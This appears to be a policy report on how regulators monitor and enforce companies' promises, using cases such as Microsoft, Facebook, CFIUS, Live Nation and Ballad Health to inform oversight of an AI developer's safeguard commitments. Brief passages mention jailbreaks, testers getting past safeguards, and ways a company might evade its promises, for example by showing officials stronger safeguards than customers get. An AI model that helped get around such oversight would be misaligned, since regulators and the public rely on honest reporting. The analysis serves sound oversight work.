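The Commission dropped the full-time trustee in March 2009. It said that Microsoft had changed its behaviour, that other companies had more opportunity to enforce their rights in national courts, and that it would hire consultants when it needed them (Redmond Channel Partner, *EC Eases Scrutiny in 2004 Microsoft Antitrust Case*, 2009).

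Nine months later, the Commission settled a separate case about Microsoft's bundling of its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. Microsoft promised that until 2014 it would show European users who had Internet Explorer as their default browser a "choice screen" offering competing browsers. The Commission made the promise legally binding but did not require a trustee, leaving Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

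The browser choice screen appeared in March 2010, and by that November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). But Microsoft failed to include the screen in the Windows 7 Service Pack 1 update, and about 15 million users in the EU did not see it from May 2011 until July 2012. Microsoft blamed a "technical error", ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case* reported. The competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, said he had "trusted the company's reports were accurate".

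Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, later estimated that it had lost six to nine million downloads because of the lapse. The screen stayed missing for 14 months even though a competitor was losing users and had every reason to complain. Mozilla could see its downloads falling, but downloads fall for many reasons, and Google's Chrome was taking users from other browsers at the time.

In March 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 for each user affected. It had never fined a company for breaking commitments of this kind. According to Out-Law News, Almunia said the Commission had left the monitoring to Microsoft because the promise was straightforward, and that it would be stricter in future.

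An official could easily have found the fault by installing Service Pack 1 on an office computer in Brussels, but apparently nobody did. A single check at the start would have missed it, because Microsoft kept its promise for the first year, until an update introduced the fault. Testers of an AI model would likewise need to repeat their checks after every significant change to the model or its safeguards.

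### What Facebook's assessors had to test

In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about who could see their information. The FTC's order banned it from misleading them again and required it to run a privacy programme, which an independent professional had to assess every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the accounting firm PwC for these assessments.

The order required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data, and explain how they met the order's requirements for the programme. The assessor also had to certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

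PwC gave that assurance for the two years from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook learned that an academic had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. His personality quiz app had collected information about the people who took the quiz and about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaches of the 2012 order. It alleged that Facebook had let apps collect data about users' friends even when those friends had limited who could see it. It also alleged that the company had used phone numbers people gave for account security to target advertising, and had screened app developers poorly.

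PwC could approve the controls during this period partly because the order asked it to test whether Facebook operated a list of controls that Facebook itself had written. For example, if a control required every developer to accept a set of rules, an assessor could pass it by confirming that a sample of developers had all clicked "accept", without finding out whether any of them obeyed the rules. The order also didn't ask the assessor whether Facebook was telling its users the truth, even though that was the subject of the order's first requirement. PwC may also have tested too little, but that is hard to judge because the public versions of its reports are heavily redacted.

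Since the 2019 settlement, the assessor has had to gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove it. In 2023, the FTC said the assessor working under these terms had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. Meta, Facebook's parent company, fought the action the FTC brought that year. One company's experience proves little, but it suggests that an assessor's instructions matter as much as its independence.

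AI officials could make the same mistake with a promise to report misuse. An auditor asked whether the company has a reporting procedure will nearly always say yes. Officials would learn more by asking how many cases the company found last quarter and how many of those it reported on time.

### How the US monitors foreign investors

The US government already monitors more than 200 security contracts with businesses that have foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, negotiates these contracts, which are called mitigation agreements. An agreement might require a company to keep certain facilities in the US, limit who can see sensitive data, or appoint a security officer approved by the government.

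CFIUS combines most of the sources in the table. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, monitoring can start with a meeting to settle what the terms mean. Companies may then have to train their staff, send regular reports and disclose even suspected violations. Some agreements add outside monitors or auditors. Since 2019, the Treasury and at least one other agency have monitored each new agreement. Officials can also inspect premises, where they interview senior executives and ordinary employees, examine records, and check who can get into buildings and computer systems.

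CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, and it made 40 site visits that year. The figures for 2024 were 242 and 79, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026) notes that a government shutdown disrupted the committee's work for about a month and a half. That is only about an eighth of the year, so the shutdown doesn't fully explain why the number of visits fell by half.

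If officials spread 40 visits a year evenly across 234 agreements, they would reach each one about once every six years. If a company broke its promise for three months, the chance of a visit during that time would be 40/234 × 3/12, or about 4%. The real chance of detection should be higher, because officials can visit the riskiest companies more often and records may reveal an old breach. Officials can also learn about breaches between visits from the company's reports and any outside monitor, but site visits are one of the few ways to check whether those sources are accurate.

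CFIUS says it found some non-compliance in 2025 and worked with companies to fix it where appropriate, often without a fine, but it doesn't say how many agreements this involved. The public can therefore see how many inspections took place but not how often companies comply.

The administration now wants fewer open-ended agreements. Its 2025 investment policy, as quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman, prefers "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". That reduces the work of monitoring, but keeping an AI model's safeguards strong is an ongoing task that a company can't complete.

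### What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can check

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, is the obvious monitor for Anthropic's promises. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026, the department had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with developers allow testing before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI can test those versions to learn how much harm a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, and the public version to learn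 how hard that would be.

CAISI's mandate is to focus on demonstrable risks, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page describes agreements with developers as voluntary and doesn't mention a right to inspect a company's records or interview its staff, which CFIUS officials have. Without those records, CAISI can't check whether a developer has kept a promise to report misuse.

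Money also limits the testing. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 budget year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 such employees if CAISI spent nothing on computers or anything else.

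Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The same article notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their summer models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses, or its findings may have stayed private.

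CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed one head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics worry that the White House could alter or bury its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models, and that nobody in government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

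### The instruction to stop publishing

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Testing was to continue. Members of both parties asked about the decision. One letter came from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, and in August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify it.

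CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026) and has since published more work on Chinese models and general guidance, so the Associated Press goes too far in saying that the centre has "stopped publishing its research". But NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no assessment of an American model since June. Such assessments were already rare. The centre's predecessor published tests of American models, conducted jointly with Britain, in late 2024.

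Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers do the same. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials should classify some technical findings, but argues that they should still publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. CFIUS publishes similar figures, even though its cases involve classified intelligence and company secrets.

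Without even that much, the public can't check the monitors' work. If CAISI found next month that an update had badly weakened Fable 5's safeguards, and Commerce chose to do nothing because it was on good terms with Anthropic, outsiders might never learn of the finding or the decision. Published results would also protect a company that had kept its promises if the government claimed otherwise.

### Why rivals may not complain

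Rivals like Bloomberg police merger promises because a breach costs them money, but an AI company's competitors lose nothing directly if it quietly stops reporting misuse.

A competitor might object if looser safeguards were winning customers, but complaining would invite officials to look at its own safeguards, because jailbreaks often work on more than one company's model. Amazon, which both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, is a counterexample, since its researchers' report led to the June shutdown. A well-placed company can therefore find a weakness and tell the government about it, but the drastic official response may make the next company hesitate.

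Independent researchers may be a more dependable source of complaints. They can build a reputation by breaking a famous model, and sometimes earn a reward, so they have a reason to keep trying after the government has lost interest. But like CAISI, they can only see what the model does, and only people inside the company know whether it went three weeks without acting on a report.

### Employees and auditors

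Employees are well placed to notice a missed deadline, but they take a risk by reporting it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law might well not protect an engineer who told Commerce that Anthropic had reported a minor misuse case late. Other whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, but breaking a promise made in a letter may not be illegal.

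The undertaking could fill that gap by having the company promise not to punish anyone who tells the government about a suspected breach, and not to use confidentiality agreements against them. This would be a small burden for an honest company. Employees who own shares would still have a reason to stay silent, because they would lose money if their complaint led to another shutdown. American securities regulators deal with this problem partly by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. As far as its published terms show, Lutnick's letter creates no fine that could fund such payments.

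An auditor could check the company's files routinely, without waiting for someone to come forward. Suppose a company logs 2,000 suspected cases of misuse in a quarter and reports 5% of them late. An auditor who reads 60 files at random has a roughly 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one late report. If only 1% are late, the chance drops to about 45%, so a sample of 60 is too small to reliably catch a company that only occasionally misses its deadlines.

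Sampling won't turn up cases that the company never logged. To test for those, officials could open ordinary accounts, ask the model for help with malicious software aimed at a sealed test network, and see whether the company reported the requests. British trading standards officers run a similar test when they send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol. If the company reported 12 of 20 planted cases, officials would have a rough idea of how much real misuse it was missing. The test would work only if the company's misuse team couldn't recognise the accounts.

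Congress has considered a broader audit system. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license outside auditors and require frontier companies to use one, Transformer reports, but companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. An auditor that went easy on a client could lose its license, which matters if the client pays for the audit, as Facebook did.

In September 2026, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing it.

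## Evasion and penalties

Even when monitors know exactly what a company did, the company can often argue that it broke no promise. Companies have got around promises about conduct in several ways, and AI companies could use all of them.

| How the company gets around the promise | Example | What it might look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the letter only | Google let staff who remembered rivals' secrets move to other jobs in the company | Block the exact technique named in the promise but not close variants |
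| Delays | Comcast disputed a condition on news channels for more than two years | Argue about a jailbreak's severity until a new model replaces the old one |
| Moves the conduct outside the promise's scope | Live Nation allegedly used its amphitheatres to put pressure on artists, when its promises concerned ticketing | Offer the same ability through a model or partner that the promise doesn't cover |
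| Puts pressure on people who might complain | Live Nation allegedly withheld concerts from venues that left Ticketmaster | Close critics' accounts; threaten staff with confidentiality agreements |
| Misleads the authority before approval | Facebook said it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp's | Let officials test stronger safeguards than customers will get |

A company that keeps to the letter of a promise may not have breached it, and Comcast may have believed its reading of the condition was correct. Live Nation's promises had problems with both disputed wording and pressure on witnesses. Clearer wording prevents many disputes, but it does much less about pressure on witnesses, because the authority may never hear from them.

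### What Live Nation promised in 2010

Live Nation is the largest concert promoter in the United States. It hires artists, often chooses where they play, and bears the loss if a concert fails. Ticketmaster sells tickets for venues, mostly under exclusive contracts of three to five years, and earns a fee on each ticket. In 2009 the two companies agreed to merge in a deal worth $889 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019).

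In January 2010, the Justice Department and seventeen states sued to stop Live Nation's merger with Ticketmaster and proposed a settlement the same day. An arena that loses Live Nation's concerts loses a lot of money, so the merged company could threaten to withhold them unless the arena used Ticketmaster. The settlement required the companies to license Ticketmaster's software to AEG, a competing promoter and venue owner, and to sell a smaller ticketing business.

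Live Nation and Ticketmaster also made promises about their conduct, which a court entered as a ten-year consent decree. The Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) quotes the two that later caused trouble. Live Nation could not retaliate against a venue for using or considering another ticket seller, and it could not make its concerts conditional on a venue avoiding Ticketmaster's competitors.

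The decree still let Live Nation use its own business judgment about where to hold concerts. Promoters often skip arenas, perhaps because the dates don't fit or the last show sold badly. Skipping one as punishment could therefore look like an ordinary booking decision.

### Violations at six unnamed venues

The department's 2020 motion described violations at six venues from 2012 to March 2019. Live Nation denied the allegations.

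In 2017, a venue requested bids for a two-year ticketing contract. Although the request covered only ticketing, a Live Nation promoter came to the meeting with Ticketmaster's staff and threatened to withhold concerts. Live Nation had expected to put on three or four shows a year at the venue. After the venue chose a competitor, Live Nation put on no shows there for a year.

Live Nation called another venue about bookings roughly every week, but stopped when the venue chose a competitor to Ticketmaster. A month later, the venue went back to Ticketmaster for unrelated reasons, and Live Nation started planning concerts there again because the venue was "back in the family". An executive at a third venue reported that Ticketmaster's president had threatened a "nuclear" response and said he would deny the threat if the executive repeated it.

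The Justice Department withheld the venues' names to protect them. It said that venues everywhere had come to expect retaliation if they left Ticketmaster. Once a company has that reputation, it no longer needs to threaten anyone, so a monitor has no threat to find when an arena renews its contract. Venues also have a financial reason not to complain, because they share in Ticketmaster's fees, as AEG (2026) pointed out in a court filing.

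The decree banned Live Nation from putting conditions on the "provision of live entertainment events". According to the department, Live Nation also disputed that this phrase covered the concerts themselves, and not just the services needed to stage them. The ban would have been nearly worthless if it excluded concerts, because those were what the venues were afraid of losing.

### The stronger decree of 2020

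No court ruled on these allegations. Live Nation agreed to a stricter decree and paid $3 million towards the government's costs, but it paid no fine for what the Justice Department considered seven years of violations. In the department's *Court Enters Judgment That Significantly Modifies and Extends Consent Decree* (2020), its antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, said the company "broke the promises they made to the court".

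The new decree ran until the end of 2025 so that most venues would complete at least one ticketing contract without threats. It made clear that withholding even one concert could be a violation, and that the government didn't have to identify the concert a venue had lost. Live Nation had to pay $1 million for each violation of either promise.

The decree also added a monitoring trustee chosen by the department. Live Nation had to report possible violations within seven days and tell venues how to complain to the government whenever it began ticketing negotiations with them. In future contempt cases, officials would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not, a lower standard than courts normally require. They could bring a case up to four years after the decree expired.

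These sensible fixes gave the department clearer wording, an outside monitor and an easier case to prove. But Live Nation still controlled concerts that arenas needed, and it still made money when those arenas chose Ticketmaster.

### The suit to break up the company

In May 2024, the department and 39 states sued Live Nation again, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. This time they wanted the court to make it sell Ticketmaster. The complaint alleged that Live Nation was still using concerts to protect Ticketmaster's contracts. It also alleged that Live Nation made artists use it as their promoter if they wanted to play in its large amphitheatres, a requirement the ticketing promises had not covered.

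The trial began in Manhattan in March 2026. According to a summary of the testimony by AEG, which competes with Live Nation and wants it broken up, Barclays Center in New York got fewer Live Nation shows after it switched to SeatGeek, a competitor, and more after it switched back. SeatGeek had started offering venues "retaliation insurance", which suggests that venues did not expect the decree to protect them.

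A week into the trial, the department settled without requiring the sale of Ticketmaster. Under the main terms listed in *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), the ban on retaliation would run for another eight years. Live Nation would sell 13 venues, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years and cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15% in its own amphitheatres. The penalty for each violation would rise to $5 million.

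Thirty-three states and Washington, D.C. refused to settle and continued the case. On 15 April, the jury found for them on every claim. It decided that Live Nation had illegally monopolised both ticketing at major concert venues and the market for large amphitheatres, and that fans had paid an average of $1.72 too much per ticket. The overcharging ran from May 2020 through 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Historic Verdict in Live Nation/Ticketmaster Trial* (2026), so all of it happened after the court had strengthened the decree.

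The jury ruled on antitrust law, not on whether Live Nation had broken the decree, so the verdict doesn't prove any particular breach. The verdict is still strong evidence that the decree failed, because its promises were meant to protect competition in ticketing.

In late November, Judge Arun Subramanian was still considering whether the federal settlement is in the public interest, and Live Nation had asked him to overturn the verdict. If the verdict stands, a trial over remedies could begin in February 2027, and appeals could last into 2028. The states want Ticketmaster sold. They also want a new monitor with real-time access to Live Nation's records and its negotiations with venues, according to a filing by the New York Attorney General (2026).

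The Justice Department argues that its settlement would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That is a fair point, since a break-up stuck on appeal helps nobody. But according to AEG, the settlement would let Live Nation defend a booking decision by citing expected demand or a rival ticket seller's "capabilities". Retaliation would then be about as hard to tell from business judgment as it was in 2010. The settlement makes more sense as a stopgap than as a replacement for selling Ticketmaster.

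### What Facebook told the European Commission

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The European Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could combine its data about a person with WhatsApp's. Facebook said in its merger filing, and again in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match the two sets of accounts automatically. The Commission approved the deal without conditions.

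In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission investigated and found that this had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million. The company said its errors had not been intentional.

The fine did not affect the approval. The Commission said it had also considered the possibility that Facebook would match the accounts, and had still found no serious problem. In a closer case, a false answer might have changed the decision, and once the truth came out, the authority would have faced the much harder job of separating two companies that had already combined.

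AI officials rely on developers to tell them what their models can do. American law already makes it a crime to knowingly give a federal agency false information about something important. Officials could make such cases easier to prove by asking an executive to sign a description of the model, its safeguards and every serious weakness the company knows about. If the company later claimed it had forgotten to mention a weakness, it would have to explain why the executive signed a list without it.

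### T-Mobile's late reports

T-Mobile signed a mitigation agreement with the US government in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint under continued German ownership. In August 2024, CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for violating the agreement. Between August 2020 and June 2021, the company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. CFIUS said the late reporting had delayed its efforts to investigate and limit any harm.

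T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data never left the law enforcement community.

The T-Mobile case is a closer match for AI than most merger cases. Like Anthropic, T-Mobile had promised to tell the government about security problems, and most of the evidence was in its own systems. The government collected a substantial penalty without cutting off T-Mobile's customers or undoing the merger. It could do this because federal law lets CFIUS penalize companies for breaking a mitigation agreement, up to the value of the transaction.

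### How big were the penalties?

The table compares these penalties with two that Microsoft and Facebook paid for breaking earlier promises. The percentages are approximate.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of a year's revenue | Share of the merger's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Nation, per violation under the 2020 decree | $1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Live Nation, per violation under the proposed 2026 decree | $5 million | 0.02% | 0.6% |
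| T-Mobile, 2024 | $60 million | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Facebook, 2017, misleading answers about WhatsApp | €110 million | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2013, missing browser screen | €561 million | 1% | No merger |
| Facebook, 2019, broken privacy order | $5 billion | 9% | No merger |

Penalties are better compared with what a company gains from a violation than with its revenue. AEG complains, correctly, that Live Nation's penalties are tiny compared with its annual revenue of more than $25 billion. But T-Mobile probably saved very little by reporting incidents late, so a penalty of only 0.08% of its revenue may be enough to make it hire more people to handle reports.

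Live Nation had much more to gain. Suppose it used a threat to win Ticketmaster a five-year contract with an arena that sells 300,000 concert tickets a year. At the jury's average overcharge of $1.72, fans would overpay by about $2.6 million over the contract. If Live Nation kept all of that, it would still profit after a single $1 million penalty, even if the government caught it every time. A $5 million penalty would remove the expected gain only if the chance of getting caught was above about 52%.

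The real figures would differ because venues take a share of the fees and the contract also brings in ordinary profit. A judge could also punish Live Nation for contempt, but that would require evidence, most likely from venues that were afraid to give it.

For years, the department's only options were a penalty that was probably too small and a break-up that was very hard to get. The lack of a remedy between the two is an even bigger problem in AI.

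### Why a shutdown is hard to threaten twice

Restoring the export controls on Anthropic would again hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, so officials would be very unlikely to do it over one misuse report that arrived four days late.

Carrying out the threat once may also make it harder to use again. Officials have now seen the cost to American businesses and the anger of allied governments. In June, they could say they were dealing with an emergency. A second shutdown, this time over a broken promise, would look more like punishment, and customers would ask why they were being punished.

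On the other hand, customers who remember the June shutdown may now keep a second supplier ready. That would make another shutdown less disruptive and therefore easier to order. Anthropic would also lose business even if it never broke a promise, because some of its customers would already be paying a competitor.

A shutdown still makes sense when a model is dangerous right now. If attackers are using it to break into hospitals, a fine next year won't stop them, and officials should end the attacks whether or not the company is to blame. When the danger has passed and the company has only failed to keep a promise, officials need a smaller penalty.

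### A ladder of smaller sanctions

The table starts with the mildest sanction. The legal powers are those that exist today.

| Sanction | Effect on existing customers | Legal basis in the US | Legal basis in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly state that the company broke a promise | None | Needs no special power, but some information is confidential | The Commission can publish its findings, except for business secrets |
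| Fine | None directly | California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework; Commerce can fine unlicensed exports | The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act |
| Ban certain users | Those users lose access | Commerce can require a licence to serve certain foreign users, if access counts as an export | The Commission can restrict a model's availability |
| Switch off certain features | People who need them lose out | No clear power, though Commerce could make it a condition of a licence | The Commission can require measures to reduce risk |
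| Delay the next release | None; they keep the current model | No general power; Commerce could require a licence for foreign access | The Commission can use interim measures if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses access | Commerce can restrict foreign access, on the same disputed theory | The Commission can order withdrawal |

European officials have enforcement tools at almost every level, despite doubt about fines for broken commitments. American officials have far fewer, because export law was written to stop goods and technology from reaching the wrong people rather than to punish late paperwork.

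California's law partly fills the gap. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic put its federal promises into that framework, breaking them could become punishable in California. But $1 million is a small sum for a company its size, and the law lets it revise its framework.

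A fine of that size might deter a company from missing a reporting deadline, but it would do little to stop one from weakening a safeguard that was costing it sales. As with any other breach, the expected fine has to exceed the gain. If weakening the safeguard would earn the company $40 million and officials had a one in four chance of noticing, the fine would have to exceed $160 million.

Delaying a company's next release has some advantages over fining it. Existing customers keep the products they have, while the company loses sales and may fall behind competitors. The penalty also scales with the company's size, because a month's delay costs a big developer more than a small one. The main drawbacks are that customers wait longer for improvements, including better security, and that the company can still use the new model internally.

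Officials need to take more care when they limit users or features. California could keep Waymo off freeways because officials could see where the problems had occurred. If a company failed to report misuse by one group of customers, officials could ban it from adding customers of that kind until an auditor had checked its records. Banning existing customers would punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

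Washington could create much of this ladder without a new law by writing it into the undertaking. The company would agree in advance to what happens after each kind of breach, as Live Nation did with its $1 million penalty. CFIUS's rules also allow mitigation agreements to set damages for a breach. For a promise to report misuse within 72 hours, the terms might look like this:

> If the company files one report late in a quarter, it publishes that fact. It pays $2 million for each further late report in the same quarter. If it deliberately withholds a report, it delays its next frontier model by 30 days. If it withholds a second report within two years, it takes on no new business customers for 90 days. None of these penalties limits the government's power to act against an immediate danger.

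The government might have to sue to collect financial penalties, and a court would expect a proper contract rather than an exchange of letters. The company might also refuse to sign. But it would have some reason to accept, because a fixed list of penalties would make it harder for officials to justify another shutdown over something minor.

The terms should reward a company for reporting its own breaches. If it paid the same penalty whether it reported a breach or officials found it, an employee who discovered an old unreported breach might say nothing. Halving the penalty for self-reported breaches would help, as long as the penalty for deliberate concealment remained much higher.

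## Renegotiation, expiry and changed circumstances

A company that finds a promise too expensive can ask the authority to change it instead of breaking it. After approval, the company usually has the stronger bargaining position, because undoing the approval would hurt the people the authority wanted to protect. By then, for example, two hospitals may have merged their wards, or thousands of businesses may have built a model into their work.

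Suppose, with invented numbers, that splitting up a merged hospital system would cost the public $400 million, and the hospitals ask to skip a duty worth $25 million to the public. If the authority's only threat is to split them up, it will grant the request, because a split would cost more than the duty is worth. It will grant each similar request for the same reason. After 20 requests, the public has lost $500 million, more than the split would have cost.

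### Ballad Health's changing terms

Some American states let competing hospitals merge under a certificate of public advantage (COPA). The state approves the merger and shields it from antitrust law, and in exchange it supervises the merged company's prices and conduct (Fuse Brown 2019, *To Oversee or Not to Oversee?*). Hospitals seek these certificates only for mergers that would otherwise be illegal, according to the FTC's *Key COPA Facts*.

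The largest such monopoly is Ballad Health, which runs 20 hospitals in Tennessee and Virginia. The two states allowed the merger that created it in 2018, over the FTC's objections. Ballad promised to meet quality-of-care targets and to provide a set amount of charity care (free or cheaper treatment for people who can't afford to pay).

Tennessee gave Ballad A grades and annual approval even though its hospitals consistently missed the quality targets. Kelman (2024), in *Tennessee gives hospital monopoly an A grade, even when it reports failure*, found that on dozens of measures Ballad earned full credit for reporting any figure, even if it missed the target. Ballad therefore had little need to renegotiate those targets.

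Ballad did need waivers for charity care, and Tennessee's monitor attached one to its report for 2021 and another to its report for 2022. The case for some relief was reasonable. Virginia had extended public health insurance to more poor adults in 2019, so fewer patients needed free treatment, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals everywhere. But if fewer people need free care, an authority can ask for something else of equal value, such as a new clinic, instead of forgiving the difference.

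By January 2025, Tennessee had restated Ballad's terms five times in seven years, according to the title page of the *Fifth Amended and Restated Terms of Certification* (2025). The Tennessee Department of Health's *COPA Official Correspondence* lists many smaller changes. In December 2021, the department approved a waiver concerning neurology services in one county. A week later, the health commissioner and the attorney general agreed to replace an exhibit to the terms with a version Ballad had proposed. These changes may all have been sensible, and Tennessee deserves credit for listing them publicly.

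The most recent restatement was partly a response to Ballad's performance. In May 2025, after more than a year of work with the company, the Tennessee Department of Health announced changes covering quality, scoring, rural hospitals and charity care. Ballad must now use all the measures behind the federal star ratings for hospitals. So an authority can tighten terms after approval, but in this case it took seven years and much bad publicity.

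### Prices after supervision ended

States have also ended their supervision altogether, through repeal or expiry. The table shows what happened to prices at three hospitals.

| Hospital | While the state supervised it | After supervision ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Health, North Carolina | Rose at least 20% in the early years | Rose at least 38% |
| Benefis, Montana | Stayed close to prices at similar hospitals | Rose at least 20% compared with similar hospitals |
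| Southern Maine Medical Center | State limited prices and profit margins at one hospital in the group | Rose 50% |

American Action Forum's *FTC Warns That Monopoly Hospitals Use State COPA Laws* quotes the figures for Mission, and RevCycleIntelligence's *FTC Urges States to Repeal COPA Laws, Prevent Illegal Hospital Mergers* gives those for Maine, where quality also got worse. Mission was formed when the only two competitors in Asheville merged. After North Carolina repealed its law, the hospital chain HCA bought Mission, a purchase the certificate would not have allowed.

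The FTC has campaigned against these certificates for years, so it had a reason to look for bad examples. Yet slides it published on the Montana case concluded that supervision did hold prices down, which makes the result more persuasive because that finding goes against the FTC's general view. After the repeal, prices at Benefis rose by 21% relative to one comparison group and 33% relative to another. By then the town had no second hospital system to keep prices down.

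Tennessee has been debating the same step. In 2026, its House of Representatives voted 79 to 14 for a bill to end Ballad's certificate by 2028, according to the Manchester Times' *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC's advice*. The FTC, which had opposed the merger, warned against ending supervision while Ballad had no competitors.

Timing was part of the problem, because a separate bill would repeal the law that lets existing hospitals object to new ones, but not until 2030. Three FTC officials pointed out in a letter, covered by the Manchester Times in *Trump FTC warns TN against repealing Ballad hospital monopoly*, that for two years Ballad would be free of its promises and still able to obstruct competitors. The House bill would keep price limits, under the attorney general, but end the health department's oversight. The price limits address the danger that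 the three price studies measured, but it is less clear who would make sure that Ballad improved its care.

### The fourth mobile network

The merger of T-Mobile and Sprint in 2020 left the United States with three national mobile networks, and the satellite TV company Dish was supposed to build a fourth. Dish committed to deadlines for building it with the FCC, which licenses the airwaves.

Dish met an important target in June 2023, when its network reached 70% of Americans, but it was running short of money. In September 2024, its parent company, EchoStar, asked for more time, and the FCC granted the full request within days. According to *FCC extends Dish's 5G deployment deadlines*, some deadlines moved from June 2025 to December 2026, and the last from December 2026 to June 2028.

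The FCC could hardly have refused the extension, because Dish's buildout promise had become more important to the agency than to the company. Blair Levin, an analyst and former FCC official, had predicted the extension, reasoning that the agency would not want to share the blame if Dish collapsed. Fierce Network's *EchoStar gets more time to meet 5G buildout requirements* quotes him describing Dish as "likely the last, best hope" of a fourth network.

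EchoStar offered new public interest commitments in return. But according to Broadband Breakfast, VTel, a small Vermont carrier, objected that FCC staff had no authority to change deadlines from the merger order without proper public input. The speed of the decision soon became a problem for EchoStar too, when President Trump's new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, attacked the extension in 2025. He threatened to revoke EchoStar's licences after Elon Musk's SpaceX, which wanted the airwaves, complained that Dish "barely uses" them, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026).

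EchoStar agreed to sell licences to AT&T and SpaceX for $42.6 billion. The FCC approved the sales in May 2026 but made EchoStar put $2.4 billion in escrow, because mobile tower owners say it abandoned contracts worth billions (Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026)). EchoStar is now shutting down its network, and its Boost Mobile customers mostly use AT&T's. One analyst called the plan for a fourth carrier "officially dead" (Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025)).

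EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, said the company had met every construction milestone and had sold the licences to resolve the FCC's concerns. The analyst thought debt and losses had forced the sale. Both explanations are plausible, and Dish might well have failed under a friendlier FCC chairman. Either way, the merger has outlasted the remedy that was meant to make it acceptable, and nobody can realistically separate T-Mobile from Sprint after six years.

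### Nvidia's promise to China

Another government can also make it illegal for a company to keep its promise. In April 2020, China approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres, on the condition that both companies keep supplying Chinese customers. Fortune (2024) reports that the condition covered Nvidia's graphics processors, which include its AI chips. From 2022, the US banned exports of the most powerful of these processors to China, so Nvidia could not fully satisfy both governments.

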